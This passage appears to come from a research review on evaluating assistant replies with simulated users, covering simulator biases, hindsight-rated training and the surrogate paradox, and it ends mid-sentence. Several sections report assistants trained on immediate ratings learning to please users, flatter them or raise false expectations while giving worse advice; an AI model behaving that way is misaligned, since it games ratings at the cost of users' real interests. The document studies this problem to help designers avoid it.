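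*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* has more direct evidence that realistic behaviour leads to better assistants. A program wrote the simulated users' personas, and the researchers improved it with an automated search that compared simulated conversations with real ones on 19 features, such as message length, early disclosure and pushback. Annotators took these simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, almost twice as often as the default ones. In conversations with real users, agents trained on the new personas had 23% higher task success than agents trained with the default simulator. The default simulator may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, but the agents may also have improved because the new personas gave them more varied practice.

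### When the assistant does part of the user's work

A simulator can also make mistakes that certain replies prevent. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) ran one simulator with five styles of assistant. The simulated user completed 62.8% of workflows correctly with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 92.8% with one that also restated the details of what it had just tried.

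In one example, the simulated user had to try five car models when booking a taxi. With the uninformative assistant, the simulated user lost track after three and moved on to the restaurant booking, so the workflow failed. The other assistant named the model just tried in each reply, and the simulated user succeeded on the fourth. Real people might also benefit from such reminders, so part of the 30-point gap could be genuine. But when the researchers made the simulator keep track of its attempts, the assistant's style had only a small effect. A system using the original simulator would have overrated replies that repeat details, because those replies compensated for the simulator's poor memory.

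### Challenging the user or agreeing

Huang found that real users pushed back about 12 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, while the gpt-6-luna simulator showed no such difference. If a designer counts pushback against a reply, scores from this simulator will omit the extra penalty that challenges would receive with real users.

Suppose, in a constructed example, that challenging the user scores 0.10 points higher than agreeing before pushback is counted, and that each pushback subtracts 1 point. With the real rates, the extra pushback lowers the score for challenging by 0.12 points, so agreeing is slightly better. Luna predicts no extra pushback, so a system using it would challenge the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicts a pushback rate 17 percentage points higher after a challenge than after agreement, so a system using it would agree.

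Luna has a larger problem that its average does not show. It disputed replies mainly when the assistant's position was wrong, whether or not the assistant had disagreed with the user. Huang had a language model judge whether each position was correct. The table regroups the results by whether the user was right.

| Share who pushed back | Real users | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong, assistant challenges | 19.3% | 21.1% |
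| User is wrong, assistant agrees | 12.2% | 58.1% |
| User is right, assistant challenges | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| User is right, assistant agrees | 7.2% | 16.2% |

Luna orders the two replies correctly when the user is right but reverses them when the user is wrong. Real users pushed back less when the assistant endorsed their mistake, but Luna pushed back far more. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

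A simulator can make this error even when its overall gap is nearly correct. Another GPT simulator, Sol 6.1, pushed back after 33.8% of challenges and 25.6% of endorsements, a gap of 8 points compared with the real gap of 12. But when the user was wrong, it pushed back after 26% of challenges and 51% of endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall gap of 20 points and also pushed back more against positions judged incorrect.

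The size of Luna's overall error depends on what counts as pushback. Luna responded to 21.2% of challenges by claiming that the assistant had misread its request, and about half of the examples Huang had checked were really disguised insistence. Counting 30% to 50% of these messages as pushback reduces the error in the gap from 12 points to between 5 and 8, and counting all of them removes it. Even then, the reversal for mistaken users remains, with Luna pushing back after 40.8% of challenges and 62.0% of endorsements, and real users after 24.5% and 15.9%.

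The analysis by correctness was exploratory and, like Huang's main comparison, did not compare two replies to the same message. Some challenges judged incorrect were unwarranted refusals, so an incorrect challenge did not always mean that the user was right about a fact.

Avoiding pushback is also a questionable goal, because with real users it favours agreement even when they are mistaken. Luna's error would happen to push the system towards correcting them, but another simulator might not make the same error. A designer who wants users to end up with accurate beliefs should therefore measure that outcome directly.

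Showing Luna examples of real users' reactions to similar replies did not make it distinguish challenges from endorsements. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. On a sample where real users' gap was 10 points, Luna's became 12. But Luna still pushed back after 41.3% of replies that endorsed a mistaken user, down from 56.6%. The new prompt also named the cue that the test measured, so Luna may just have followed the instruction.

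### Meeting an unfamiliar, worse assistant

A designer often wants to test an assistant that behaves differently from those in the simulator's training data. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. They randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to one that subtly misread requests, focused on trivial details and used a deliberately weakened search.

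People were more satisfied with the good assistant than with the bad one (0.38 versus 0.23) and less frustrated (0.06 versus 0.16). The share who accepted a recommendation was also higher with the good assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Language models that judged the same conversations ranked the assistants correctly but tended to exaggerate the gap.

*ConvApparel*, a Google Research article about the project (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), describes how three simulators responded to the bad assistant, which none had seen before. The first had only a prompt, the second also saw similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was trained on human conversations. The prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, while the other two showed noticeably more frustration and rejected more recommendations.

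Too much patience shrinks the gap between good and bad replies. That doesn't reverse a ranking by itself, but it means a smaller bias in another behaviour can. A simulator can avoid this weakness even if its conversations are recognisably simulated. A model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones caught nearly all the simulated ones, including those from the two simulators that adapted. But the bad assistant was deliberately bad, so the test doesn't show whether these simulators would notice the smaller differences between two reasonable replies.

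### Traces of the old assistant

Researchers often give a simulated user a profile drawn from a real conversation. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) explain how this can distort tests of a new assistant. If the profile draws on the whole conversation, it includes behaviour that the old assistant caused. A user labelled "easily frustrated" may just have received bad answers. The simulated user then becomes frustrated even if the new assistant does everything right. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *look-ahead bias*, because information from the end of the old conversation affects the simulated user from the start.

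In the paper's example, a shopper makes a vague request, and the old assistant recommends each of two items half the time. Shoppers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended and the second 20% of the time, so half of the conversations end in a purchase. If each simulated shopper's profile records whether the real shopper bought something, half of the simulated shoppers buy whatever the assistant recommends and the other half never buy. A new assistant that always recommends the first item would make a sale in 80% of real conversations but only 50% of simulated ones.

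By the same reasoning, an assistant that always recommends the second item also scores 50%, although its real rate is 20%. The two assistants tie in simulation despite a real gap of 60 points, even though the simulator used the same profiles for both.

If the whole conversation determines the label $z$, as it does here, the simulator multiplies the real probability of a conversation by one factor for each turn:

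$$\frac{P_{\text{old}}(z \mid h, u)}{P_{\text{old}}(z \mid h, u, a)}$$

Here $h$ is the conversation before the turn, $u$ is the user's message, $a$ is the assistant's reply, and the probabilities come from conversations with the old assistant. For a purchase after the first recommendation, the factor is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, which turns 0.8 into 0.5. After the second, it is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, which turns 0.2 into 0.5. If the label doesn't depend on what the assistant does, the factor is always 1 and the bias disappears.

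Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this on an extended version of ConvApparel, in which people shopped for footwear with assistants of different styles. They trained simulators on conversations with nine of the assistants and tried them on four others. The table covers two of those four, a wordy "Domain Expert" and a very terse "Efficient Matchmaker", and shows how often users expressed negative sentiment and how often they refined their request step by step.

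| Source of behaviour | Negative sentiment: Expert | Negative sentiment: Matchmaker | Refinement: Expert | Refinement: Matchmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 13.4% | 11.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| Fixed profile | 18.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Fixed profile and assistant's instructions | 15.1% | 16.4% | 25.0% | 32.6% |
| State updated each turn | 14.5% | 18.2% | 22.3% | 24.8% |
| Updated state and assistant's instructions | 13.6% | 12.2% | 31.2% | 40.9% |

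The simulator that used a fixed profile from the whole conversation reversed the order of the two assistants on both measures, refinement and sentiment. One remedy replaced the profile with an estimate of the user's mood and intent, updated at each turn from the conversation so far. Another gave the simulator the assistant's instructions. Either remedy alone corrected the order only for refinement, while using both also corrected it for sentiment.

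This comparison comes closer to demonstrating a reversal than the τ-bench studies do, because real users tried both assistants. But it covers whole assistants rather than single replies, and the real difference in sentiment was only 1.5 points. The simulators also talked to a model trained to imitate the assistants, which may have added errors.

A third remedy is to limit the profile to facts fixed before the conversation began, such as the user's original goal. An assistant choosing its next reply can also safely include anything the user has said so far, since the candidate replies can't have influenced it.

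A simulated user given a profile of the whole conversation can also disclose requirements too early, because it starts with every requirement that the real user worked out along the way. In WildChat, real users wrote highly detailed requests 11.5% of the time, compared with 24.5% for a simulator trained with a summary of the whole conversation and 41.2% for one that had the summary only in its prompt. The simulator that updated the user's state at each turn still wrote such requests 21.1% of the time, so removing this look-ahead bias did not remove all of the excess detail.

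## How simulated ratings and short-term reactions reverse rankings

A simulated user can behave just like a real one throughout a conversation and still rank the replies incorrectly, because its final rating may be biased or may come too early to reflect what the reply leads to.

### Simulators that favour their own model

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on 213 conversations that call for emotional skill, such as comforting someone who has lost a job or refusing a late refund without making the customer angrier. The simulated user also did the scoring, adjusting two numbers between 0 and 100 after each reply, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. The final score, from −100 to 100, shows how far these numbers moved from their starting point towards a realistic success or a clear failure.

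Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each served as the simulator, and both were also among the 15 models under test. For comparison, 42 annotators played the same users, talked to two anonymous models side by side, and chose the one that handled the situation better. The human ranking comes from 4,416 of these choices. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max as user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Rank with people |
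|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each simulator ranked its own model eight places higher than the other simulator did. Qwen3-Max gave itself 20.6 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 14.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave itself 23.3 and Qwen3-Max 14.8. People ranked both models in the middle.

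Two cases are weak evidence for how strong self-preference is. The simulators also differed by 9.2 points on MiniMax-M2.5, which is neither simulator's own model, so a gap of this size can have other causes. Qwen3-Max also did not favour its close relative Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, ranking it seventh, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and people both ranked it sixth.

Self-preference is a shared bias only if it raises every candidate response's rating by the same amount, as may happen when they all come from one model. It is response-specific when the candidates come from different models, or when some are closer to the simulator's own style than others. *EIBench* compared whole assistants, so it doesn't show how often self-preference varies among replies from a single model.

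### Simulators that agree with each other but not with people

Zhu and colleagues removed the self-scored models and compared the rankings again. Spearman's rho was 0.93 between the two simulators, 0.82 between Qwen3-Max and people, and 0.70 between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and people. The simulators agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so a designer who used one to check the other would have been too confident in both.

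Two weak models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, also raise all three correlations because they came 14th and 15th in every ranking. Without them, the published ranks give a rho of about 0.87 between the two simulators, but only 0.71 and 0.52 between each simulator and people.

Some of the remaining errors are large. Both simulators ranked Kimi K2.6 above Gemini 3 Flash, but the ratings calculated from the annotators' choices imply that people would prefer Gemini 3 Flash about 68% of the time. Both simulators also put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, although people would prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro to it about 60% of the time.

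Based on a sample of the conversations, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people were more sensitive than the simulators to how a model positioned itself relative to the user. The Gemini models often used phrases that put the model and the user on the same side, while Claude more often spoke as an outside helper. Kimi sometimes included an inner monologue in its replies, which several annotators found unnatural. The simulators may have given such cues too little weight. This explanation is tentative, since nobody varied the phrasing while keeping the rest of the reply the same.

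The human ranking has limits too. The annotators were acting out a written profile, so they were judging which model would have calmed an angry customer without being angry customers themselves. Zhu and colleagues also kept only annotators whose trial choices matched experts' choices more than 70% of the time.

Training a model on a simulator's scores can make that simulator's preferences matter more. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-Max, which raised its score with that simulator from 3.4 to 28.7, higher than any of the 15 original models. Much of the improvement carried over when DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted as the user, with the score rising from 5.8 to 18.9, but the trained model ranked only eighth. The human comparison didn't include the trained model.

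### The order in which the options appear

A simulated user that compares several conversations may favour one because of where it appears in the list. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured this in an experiment with 530 people from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four models at once, in up to four sessions on different kinds of topic, and ranked them at the end of each session. The four models were:

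- a generic Llama model
- a Llama model with information about the participant in its prompt
- a version fine-tuned on many people's preferences
- a version fine-tuned on the same preferences that had also learned from the participant's own earlier ratings

GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile of their background, values and stated preferences. In one condition, it read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations and then ranked the models. The table also shows how well people's rankings agreed with the ratings they gave in the same session, which indicates how much agreement a simulator could reasonably achieve.

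| | People | GPT-4o reading people's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Chose the person's favourite model | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the first model shown best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last model shown best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Simulated users who held their own conversations gave the four models the same overall ranking as people did. The personalised fine-tuned model came first, then the other fine-tuned model, the generic model and the prompted one. Simulated users who read the human conversations swapped the top two. That swap would have mattered little, because people's ratings of those two models differed by only about 1.5 points out of 100.

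Agreement in individual sessions was much weaker. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.11 means the simulator ordered about 56% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0.22 means 61%. Reading the real conversations made GPT-4o better at predicting one person's ranking but slightly worse at ordering the models overall. The overall order is a poor way to choose between the two methods because there were only four models, and two of them were nearly equal.

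Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of the models, so position bias favoured each model equally often and mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking. It doesn't cancel out in a single comparison. In a hypothetical example, simulated users choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time when A appears first and 30% of the time when it appears second. A loses with 30% of the votes if the system always lists B first, but wins with 60% if the system shows each order equally often.

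With four candidates, rotating the list three times puts each candidate in each position once. A designer can also avoid the list by having the simulated user rate each conversation separately, but this may produce many ties, as it did when Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score responses.

### Qualities that earn higher ratings

Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score the assistants' replies for several qualities, including relationship-seeking, which means acting like a social companion instead of a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. When people ranked the models, each extra point for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale raised a model's odds of being ranked first by 12%. The corresponding figures for simulated users who held their own conversations imply that each point lowered the odds by about 4%.

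A constructed example shows how this could reverse a choice, assuming that these associations for whole conversations also hold for single replies. Reply A scores 4 points higher than reply B on relationship-seeking, and B scores 1 point higher on specificity, which multiplied the odds by 1.33 with people and about equally with simulated users. The odds that a real user prefers A are then

$$\frac{1.12^4}{1.33} \approx 1.18$$

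so A wins about 54% of the time. With simulated users the odds are $0.96^4/1.33 \approx 0.64$, so A wins only 39% of the time.

Simulated users did reproduce some of people's other preferences. Both groups favoured longer conversations and more sycophantic ones, in which the assistant gave unwarranted praise or agreed too readily. Each extra point of sycophancy raised by 18% the odds that people would rank a conversation first, and Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in this effect between people and simulated users.

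In conversations with real users, a more sycophantic message from either the user or the model tended to be followed by a more sycophantic reply from the other. With simulated users, the model's next reply tended to be less sycophantic when the user's message was more so. Simulated rollouts could therefore fail to show how far flattery would escalate after a flattering candidate response.

Simulated users may do as much harm when they match people's preferences as when they get them wrong. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on people's preferences made the models more sycophantic and relationship-seeking, and people rated both qualities higher. In the month-long experiment with a relationship-seeking AI, relationship-seeking behaviour improved mood temporarily but did not improve long-term wellbeing. A simulator that gives this behaviour little weight predicts ratings less accurately, but it might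 help a designer choose responses that leave users better off some weeks later.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

A user's rating at the end of a chat depends partly on what the user expects to happen next, and the assistant has helped shape that expectation. A shopper told that a television has a certain feature will be satisfied until the television arrives without it. Training on such ratings can therefore teach an assistant to raise expectations instead of giving good advice.

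The method in *RLHS*, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, moves the rating to a later point:

1. The assistant advises a simulated user.
2. The simulated user decides what to do, such as which product to buy.
3. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates the consequence, such as whether the product meets the user's needs.
4. The simulated user rates the assistant after learning the consequence.
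5. Training makes the higher-rated behaviour more likely.

The researchers tested this in a simulated shop. The assistant could see the true features and prices of three products, while the user had to ask about them. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without a required feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product was worth 1.

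Training on immediate ratings made the assistant more pleasing but less useful. One version of Llama-2-7B trained this way reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its advice had an average true value of −0.71. Training the same model with hindsight gave a lower rating of 0.41 but a higher true value of 0.18. A designer who compared the two by immediate simulated ratings would have chosen the worse assistant.

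The study also included 200 people, who used versions of Llama-3-8B in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the assistant once they had made their decision. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | True value | Return rate |
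|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before participants learned the outcome, their ratings of the assistants differed by only 0.05 points, well within the margin of error. Afterward, one assistant was clearly better. The human results therefore show that immediate ratings did not capture a large difference, but not that people reliably preferred the worse assistant at first. The evidence also comes from comparing whole assistants in a task with invented requirements, where participants read whether a product was suitable but never had to use it.

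How far ahead the simulation has to look depends on how late the important consequences come. *RLHS* gives a bound for a user whose total benefit is a sum of rewards, in which each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of correct consequences, the estimated difference between two assistants is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

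where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If each step counts half as much as the last, three steps are enough to keep the error to 0.25. If each step counts 90% as much, it takes 41 steps. A purchase that either has a feature or lacks it is an easy case, while advice about a career might need a very long simulation.

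### Following advice and feeling better

When an assistant gives personal advice, a designer might measure whether users follow it. This comes later than a rating and seems closer to a real benefit. The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues measured both advice-following and wellbeing, so it can show how good a proxy advice-following is for wellbeing.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. These eight varied in whether the model's prompt emphasised safety, asked for concrete actions, and included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, participants talked to the model about hobbies and interests, which also led to some advice. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

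Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The researchers combined ten measures of mood, health and social life into one wellbeing score and measured how it had changed since before the chat. The table shows how that change differed between groups.

| Comparison | Right after the chat | 2–3 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
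| Personal problem compared with hobbies (randomised) | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Followed advice compared with did not, personal problem (not randomised) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Followed advice compared with did not, hobbies (not randomised) | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Discussing a personal problem left people feeling slightly worse at the end of the chat than chatting about hobbies did, but the difference was no longer detectable two to three weeks later. A simulator that correctly predicted users' mood at the end of the chat would still favour changing the subject to hobbies.

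People who followed advice improved more than people who didn't, yet the conversations that led more people to follow advice didn't improve average wellbeing. One explanation is that people who are ready to change their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The similar pattern in the hobby group fits this explanation. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, so some may have exaggerated both how much they followed it and how much they improved.

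The trial doesn't rule out that following the advice helped. Discussing a personal problem raised the share who followed advice by only 16 percentage points. Even if following advice caused the whole gain of 0.11, the group's average would have risen by only about $0.16 \times 0.11 \approx 0.02$. The 95% interval for the difference at follow-up runs from −0.07 to 0.04, so the trial could easily have missed an effect that small.

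In another comparison, the rate of advice-following put personalised and non-personalised advice in the right order. When the model had personal information about participants, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% otherwise, and later wellbeing was 0.05 higher. But the extra advice-following could explain less than a tenth of that gain, even if following advice raised wellbeing by the full 0.11. If the effect is real, personalisation probably helped mostly in some other way.

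Immediate reactions also change as people get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship topics with an AI on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. But personalisation also affected how participants sought advice and shared information, and a rating after one conversation could miss such differences.

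### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers often face the same problem. A trial may measure an early marker, such as blood pressure, as a *surrogate* for strokes or deaths, which would take years to observe. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse.

In a constructed example, reply A is frank and reply B is flattering. The surrogate is whether the user is satisfied at the end of the chat, and the outcome is whether they are better off a month later.

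| Constructed example | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 50% | 80% |
| Better off, among satisfied users | 80% | 60% |
| Better off, among dissatisfied users | 40% | 20% |
| Better off, all users | 60% | 52% |

B satisfies 80% of users, and A satisfies 50%. With either reply, satisfied users are 40 percentage points more likely than dissatisfied ones to be better off. B still leaves fewer users better off, because $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52$, compared with $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.60$ for A. A simulator that predicted satisfaction perfectly would choose B, with a regret of 8 percentage points.

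The figures could arise as follows. Half of the users have an easy problem and half have a hard one. With A, everyone with an easy problem is satisfied and 80% of them are better off later, while nobody with a hard problem is satisfied and 40% are better off later. B gets the same results as A on easy problems. It satisfies 60% of the users with hard problems by telling them there is nothing to worry about, so fewer of them look for help and only 24% end up better off. Satisfied users tend to do better because they are more likely to have easy problems, and satisfying more users doesn't make their problems easier.

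Problem difficulty here is a *confounder*, something that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) traces the paradox to unmeasured confounders and to the missing long-term outcome. It also uses a stricter definition of a surrogate, in which improving the surrogate must cause better outcomes on average. The paradox can occur even under this definition, because a treatment may also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. For example, a flattering reply could help a user by improving their mood but do them more harm through the false information it contains.

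A strong correlation between satisfaction and wellbeing doesn't make satisfaction a safe basis for choosing replies. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a treatment can raise a surrogate, a measure used in place of the outcome, and still lower the outcome, even when the two are positively associated.

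*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from Parast and colleagues (2024), that together rule out the paradox. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the short-term measures after replies A and B, and $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ the later outcomes, with higher values better for both.

| Condition | In symbols | Does the example meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| With each reply, users with a higher short-term measure do at least as well later | $P(Y_A > y \mid S_A = s)$ and $P(Y_B > y \mid S_B = s)$ do not fall as $s$ rises | Yes, 80% against 40% and 60% against 20% |
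| B makes every level of the short-term measure at least as easy to reach | $P(S_B > s) \ge P(S_A > s)$ for every $s$ | Yes, 80% against 50% |
| At the same short-term level, users who got B do at least as well later as users who got A | $P(Y_B > y \mid S_B = s) \ge P(Y_A > y \mid S_A = s)$ for every $s$ | No, 60% against 80% and 20% against 40% |

Splitting the change from A to B into two steps shows why the conditions work. The first step raises satisfaction from 50% to 80% but keeps A's later success rates. The share who are better off rises from 60% to 72%, and the first two conditions guarantee that this step can't do harm. The second step replaces A's success rates with B's, and the share falls to 52%. The third condition would have prevented this fall.

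A designer can check only the second condition from short-term results alone. Checking the third requires later outcomes for people who got the new reply, and the surrogate was supposed to replace those outcomes. The designer might rely on outcomes from similar past replies, but a new reply can satisfy people for a different reason.

Ruling out harm on average also doesn't rule out harm to some individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases in which a treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse, and a better surrogate makes nobody's outcome worse, yet the treatment makes some people's outcomes worse. If the treatment harms no individual, the average version of the paradox can't occur either.

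### When the simulated consequences are wrong

Hindsight simulation avoids the surrogate paradox if it predicts the later outcome correctly. *RLHS* argues that it can help even with an imperfect world model, as long as the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant said. The assistant then can't gain by misleading the user. For example, if it falsely claims that a product has a feature, the simulated product will still lack that feature.

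An experiment in the simulated shop supports this. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, the true value of the advice fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. However, the consequence of the advice was easy to simulate because it depended mainly on whether a product had a required feature.

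An error that doesn't depend on the assistant's words can still favour one reply, because different replies lead users to take different actions. In a constructed example, reply A persuades the user not to buy a product, which is worth 0. Reply B persuades the user to buy it, which is worth 1 if the product suits them and −1 if it doesn't. The product suits 30% of users, so B is worth −0.4 on average. If the world model's estimate is 45%, B's estimated value is −0.1 and the system still correctly chooses A, but if the estimate is 60%, B's estimated value is 0.2 and the system wrongly chooses B.

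A world model can also reintroduce the surrogate paradox. Suppose a simulator has learned from conversations with reply A that 80% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users are better off a month later. It then simulates the flattering reply B, correctly predicts that 80% of users will be satisfied, and applies the rates it learned from A. It predicts that 72% of users will be better off with B and 60% with A, so the system chooses B, although only 52% of users are actually better off with B. The system compares outcomes after a simulated month, but it still predicts them from how satisfied users were at the end of the chat.

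## How to decide whether a particular simulated ranking can be trusted

Suppose a simulator estimates that one response has a success rate 0.06 higher than another. The designer can act on that ranking, treat the two responses as tied, or test them on people. The sensible option depends on how inaccurate the simulator's estimates have been for similar pairs and how serious a wrong choice would be.

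### Comparing the margin with past errors

The designer needs a record of earlier response pairs tested on both simulated users and real people. For each pair, subtracting the real difference in outcomes from the simulated difference gives the net response-specific bias. Sorting the record by type of response shows whether the simulator tends to favour one type, such as immediate answers over clarifying questions.

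In a constructed case, the simulator has overrated immediate answers relative to questions by 0.02 on average, and this bias varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.05. It now puts an immediate answer ahead of a question by 0.06. The order is right if the bias for this pair is less than 0.06. If the biases follow a normal distribution, the chance of that is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m-\mu}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.06-0.02}{0.05}\right) = \Phi(0.8) \approx 0.79$$

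where $m$ is the simulated margin, $\mu$ is the mean bias towards the favoured type, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the bias, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 95% chance, the margin would have to be about 0.10. If the simulator had put the question ahead by 0.06, against its usual bias, the chance would already be 95%.

Noise in the human data can make the simulator look worse than it is. If 200 people tried each response in the earlier pairs, sampling noise alone would give the recorded errors a standard deviation of about 0.05. The designer should subtract the variance due to this noise from the variance of the recorded errors. For example, if the recorded errors had a standard deviation of 0.07, the simulator's own errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.05.

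The formula also assumes that large and small real gaps are equally likely beforehand. If real gaps are usually small, more of a 0.06 margin is likely to come from bias. If they are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance of a correct order falls from 79% to 71%. A designer with a long record of earlier pairs can avoid this assumption by checking how often the order was right for pairs with similar margins.

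A record of a simulator's bias on earlier pairs of responses may not apply to a new pair. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) discusses predicting long-term outcomes from short-term measures with a model trained on earlier users. This requires similar users, similar treatments and a stable relationship between the measures and the outcome. A record of simulator bias needs much the same conditions, so a new simulator or a new kind of response needs new human tests. The earlier pairs should also include responses that the simulator ranked first among many, because choosing the top-ranked response favours those the simulator overrates.

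The mean bias has to be estimated from human data, because an apparent bias may be a preference that people share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected automated judges for favouring long texts. On a set of summaries where people also scored longer ones higher, the correction lowered the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

Netflix has run a similar check on predictions of long-term results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on early predictions with decisions based on two months of data. They agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time. But only 79% of the changes Netflix would have approved using the predictions had a significant benefit after two months, and it would have missed 35% of the changes that did. These figures imply that at most about a tenth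 of the comparisons showed a significant benefit, so most of the agreement was on changes without one.

A short validation record with no visible bias is only weak evidence that a simulated ranking can be trusted. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects experience from industry, reports that such validations often have little statistical power to detect violations of key assumptions.

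### What more rollouts can and cannot fix

The 79% figure assumes enough rollouts to make noise negligible. With fewer rollouts, the noise adds to the uncertainty about bias. The table uses success rates near 50% and assumes that the simulated margin is still 0.06.

| Constructed example: rollouts per response | Standard deviation of noise in the margin | Standard deviation of bias | Chance the order is right |
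|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.158 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.05 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 79% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.05 | 79% |

Every rollout has the same bias, so the chance levels off at 79%. A human test with 200 people per response also estimates the gap with a standard error of about 0.05. So after correction for its mean bias, this simulator is about as accurate as that test, however many rollouts it runs.

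Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) estimated such numbers for surveys in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* In their example, 40% of real students answer a test question correctly, but 60% of simulated students do. With 18 or more simulated students, the confidence interval is too narrow to include the true 40%. They therefore looked for the largest number of simulated answers that still gave intervals containing the human average for most of a set of earlier questions.

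By this method, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on questions about social opinions. On school mathematics questions, each of the eight models in the study was worth about 20 or fewer. These figures measure how well the models estimate levels, so shared bias lowers a model's figure even though that bias would cancel in a ranking.

### What a direct human test costs

A direct test randomly assigns people to response A or B and compares the outcomes. If the real success rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of people needed for each response is

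$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so four out of five such studies would detect the difference. For success rates of 0.50 and 0.44, $n$ is about 1,080. At SimulatorArena's cost per conversation, testing both responses would cost $11,500 to $14,000. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the cost.

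A designer who only has to choose between the two responses needs fewer people. With about 370 people per response, the better response ranks first 95% of the time, although the difference will often not be statistically significant.

A test like this is useful only for a recurring choice, such as whether to answer immediately or ask questions first when users want help with a cover letter.

### Combining a small human sample with many simulations

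*Prediction-powered inference* lets a designer use a biased simulator to make a human test more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine a small set of real measurements with many predictions while keeping the statistical conclusions valid. For two responses, it could work like this:

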